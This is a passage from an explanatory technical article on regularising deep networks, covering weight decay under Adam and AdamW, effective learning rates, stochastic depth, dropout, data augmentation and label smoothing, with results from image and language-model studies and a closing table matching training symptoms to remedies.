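Weight decay and a penalty on squared weights in the loss have different effects under Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) pointed out that the penalty's contribution to the gradient is divided too. If two weights both equal 1, the penalty might add 0.01 to each gradient. But if those gradients typically have sizes 10 and 0.1, the penalty's pull after the division is 0.001 on the first weight and 0.1 on the second. Their method, AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate step that skips this division, so both shrink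 by the same proportion. In image networks, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower in relative terms than that of Adam with the penalty in the loss.

### Decay as a change in the learning rate

Small weights can make a network simpler only if their size affects its predictions. Halving the weights of a layer followed by a normalisation layer leaves the predictions the same, because the normalisation layer rescales the output. But the next training step then changes those weights by a larger proportion. Adam's steps have roughly the same size however large the weights are, so a step of size 0.1 changes a weight matrix of size 10 by 1% and one of size 5 by 2%. The effective learning rate is therefore η/|W|, where η is the learning rate and |W| is the size of the matrix.

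D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, tested weight decay on a language model with 124 million parameters. Even without decay, the model's loss on unseen text was almost equal to its training loss, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Decay still lowered the final training loss. They reproduced the whole loss curve without decay by adjusting the learning rate to match the effective rate of the run with decay at every step. Decay was still useful at the lower numerical precision common in language-model training, where the matched run without it diverged.

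Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, made 26 comparisons between runs with very different learning rates and weight sizes but the same ratio of learning rate to weight size. The models had 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The runs differed in loss by less than 0.005 on average, whereas changing only the random seed of one model made a difference of 0.011 to 0.016. The match got worse when they removed some of the normalisation. They could not explain why the match is so close, since rescaling a transformer's weights does affect its predictions somewhat.

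If weight decay works through the effective learning rate, how much it helps should depend on the learning-rate schedule. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compares decay with a method that resets the weights to a fixed size after every step. The fixed-size method ended with a lower loss than decay when the learning rate fell smoothly throughout training, but a much higher loss when the rate stayed constant until a final drop. Decay can also destabilise training. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) attributes sudden spikes in the loss to the combination of decay and normalisation.

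### Strong decay for repeated data

Weight decay matters more when a network sees the same data many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens. With the usual decay coefficient of 0.1, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher loss on unseen text than a 600-million-parameter one, even after tuning the learning rate and number of passes for each size. When they tuned the decay as well, every increase in size lowered the loss. The best coefficients ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest.

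Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how quickly repetition does harm. In their simplest formula, the loss on unseen text is the loss expected from the same number of fresh tokens, plus

P · R · N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. For a model with 250 million parameters and 100 million tokens, each extra pass adds 2.5P. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. In a single pass R is zero, and there the stronger decay only raised the loss.

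In single-pass training, the best weight decay seems to fall as the pass gets longer. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports best values of 0.5 to 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and lower values for models trained on more. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that a model trained on 96 tokens per parameter learned faster with no weight decay.

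These results show that strong decay limits overfitting, but not how. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that it never works by keeping the weights small. They trained image networks for many passes over the data, and the networks ended with weights of the same size and the same training loss, but their test errors depended on the learning rate. They conjecture that decay stops the training loss from reaching zero, which keeps the random differences between batches large enough to steer training towards networks whose outputs react less to small changes in the weights.

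If a network has been made deeper with λ held fixed, raising λ in proportion to the horizon restores the original penalty, but only when each block has one trained matrix and no normalisation. In ordinary ResNets and transformers, it is safer to retune the weight decay at each depth.

### Stochastic depth

Stochastic depth shortens a ResNet during training by randomly skipping some of its blocks (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016, *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*). For each batch of training examples, block k stays active with probability p(k), called its survival probability. Otherwise the batch skips the block through its shortcut, which saves computation. At test time every block runs, and the correction that block k adds to its input is multiplied by p(k) to match its average contribution during training.

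The survival probability falls in a straight line with depth:

p(k) = 1 − (k/L) · (1 − p(L))

Early blocks nearly always stay active, because later ones build on the simple features they detect. With p(L) = 0.5, the expected number of active blocks is

p(1) + … + p(L) = (3L − 1)/4

This is about 40 of the 54 blocks in a 110-layer network and 450 of the 600 in a 1,202-layer one. Training took about a quarter less time. The test errors were:

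| Network | All blocks always active | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, CIFAR-10 | 6.41% | 5.25% |
| 1,202 layers, CIFAR-10 | 6.67% | 4.91% |
| 152 layers, ImageNet | 21.78% | 21.98% |

At 1,202 layers, stochastic depth lowered the error by 1.8 points, about five standard errors. It is less certain that the method made the extra layers helpful instead of harmful. Going from 110 to 1,202 layers raised the error by 0.3 points without stochastic depth and lowered it by 0.3 points with it. Each change is about one standard error. The 1,202-layer baseline also had a lower error in this experiment than the 7.93% in the original experiment by He and colleagues.

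Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for why stochastic depth helps. It produced larger gradients in the first layer, which should make training easier. Randomly skipping blocks also trains many networks of different depths that share their weights, and the full network roughly averages their predictions. The method brought no gain on ImageNet, though they suggest a larger network might benefit. Skipping too many blocks can increase error. In *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (2021), a 56-layer network that kept each block with a probability of 30% during training had a CIFAR-10 error of 10.2%, against 7.1% for the same network trained with every block.

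Language-model developers have mostly abandoned random layer dropping, but Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, argue for bringing it back after more than 2,400 training runs. In an early test, skipping 10% of the layers raised the loss on unseen text by about 3%. They recommend skipping later layers more often and skipping less as training goes on. With these settings, models reached a similar or lower loss with up to 25% less computation. These models could also exit early or skip middle layers with little loss of accuracy. When the training data is seen only once, layer dropping mainly saves computation. When the data is repeated, it also regularises, and *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports that it prevented overfitting in the language model BERT over many passes.

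### Dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. This makes the network thinner during training, whereas stochastic depth makes it shorter. Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, but its benefit depends on the network. Huang and colleagues found that it gave practically no improvement in a 110-layer ResNet with batch normalisation.

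Dropout does harm in single-pass language-model training. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two Pythia models, of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with dropout rates from 0 to 30%. The models without dropout had the lowest loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than using none. Developers had already been moving away from dropout. BERT and GPT-2 used a rate of 10%, while the reports on the LLaMA models mention no dropout. Liu and colleagues still used dropout for fine-tuning, which passes over a small data set several times.

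### Data augmentation

Augmentation, such as mirroring a photograph or shifting it by a few pixels, makes memorising harder because the network rarely sees exactly the same input twice. It can reduce error more than any other remedy described here. The 110-layer ResNet of Huang and colleagues had a CIFAR-10 error of 13.63% without augmentation and 6.41% with it. Stochastic depth without augmentation reduced the error to 11.66%.

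Text has no obvious equivalent of a mirror image, and augmentation is hardly needed when a model trains on each text only once. To study repeated text, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Without augmentation, the model's loss on unseen text reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose for the rest of training. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the correct next token, lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to pass 28.

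Some of that gain probably makes up for weak weight decay, which Chen and colleagues had set to 0.033. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) first tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes together, which cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. Adding a second loss on inputs with randomly hidden tokens then helped much less, lowering the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this improvement is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text.

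### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a small share β of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all K classes. With β = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. Extreme confidence then raises the training loss, so the method addresses the case in which test loss rises while the number of mistakes stays the same.

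*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that label smoothing brings a classifier's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but makes the network a worse teacher for a smaller one that learns to imitate its outputs. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that instruction tuning makes language models overconfident. Using label smoothing during tuning reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy and barely changed accuracy. The benefit was clear in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and much weaker in the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. Developers had not widely adopted label smoothing for fine-tuning.

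### More data, width or several networks

Fresh data removes the need for most of these methods, though it does not help a network that fails to train. D'Angelo and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet for 5 million steps on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million images. With 5 million images, the generalisation gap vanished, and weight decay only made training slightly faster and more accurate. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) found that, when text is plentiful, training once on new text is far more efficient than repeating old text with dropout.

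Regularisation can partly make up for a lack of training data. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match their best one, which combines strong weight decay with averaging the outputs of several separately trained models. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each gave better results than they estimate a single model of unlimited size would. Averaging requires running every model for each prediction, but they also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight, which kept 83% of the gain from averaging.

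For the same compute, training a larger model for fewer passes over the data can also work better than training a smaller one for more. Lovelace and colleagues used the same compute and the same 500 million tokens of text to train a model with 700 million parameters for 10 passes and one with 2.2 billion for 3. The larger model had a lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), at 17.7 against 20.4. The models were compared by total size, so the result does not show whether the extra parameters should go into width or depth.

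Widening a network is worth trying before deepening it when training error is near zero and the data set is small, as in the experiments of Nichani and colleagues. Bello and colleagues gained more from depth than from width when they trained for a long time on ImageNet.

### Matching the symptom to the remedy

Training and test curves, plotted against depth or training time, narrow down which remedy to try first.

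| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test error both rise with depth | Failure to train | Shortcuts, reordered blocks, stochastic depth | Strong for shortcuts in image networks |
| Training error falls while test error rises | Overfitting | More data, augmentation, stronger decay, early stopping | Strong for images; for repeated text, mostly models of up to about 1 billion parameters |
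| Training error is near zero at every depth, and test error rises | A worse perfect fit | Stochastic depth, more width, fewer layers | Thin: a few experiments on small images |
| Test error rises with depth at a fixed λ, in blocks with one trained matrix and no normalisation | A weaker effective penalty | λ in proportion to the horizon | Exact in theory, thin in practice |
| Test loss rises but the number of mistakes does not | Overconfidence | Label smoothing, early stopping | Good for classifiers, thin for small language models |
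| Training and test loss are equal, and both are too high | Too little training, or poor optimisation | No dropout, a retuned learning rate and decay, a larger model | Good for removing dropout, mixed for the best decay |
| Error is low on unseen inputs but high on shifted ones | Discarded features | More varied data, augmentation, features from an earlier layer | Moderate for images, thin for text |
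| Early exits are right where the last layer is wrong | Destructive overthinking | Early exits with a confidence threshold | Thin: they save compute, but no threshold recovers all the lost answers |
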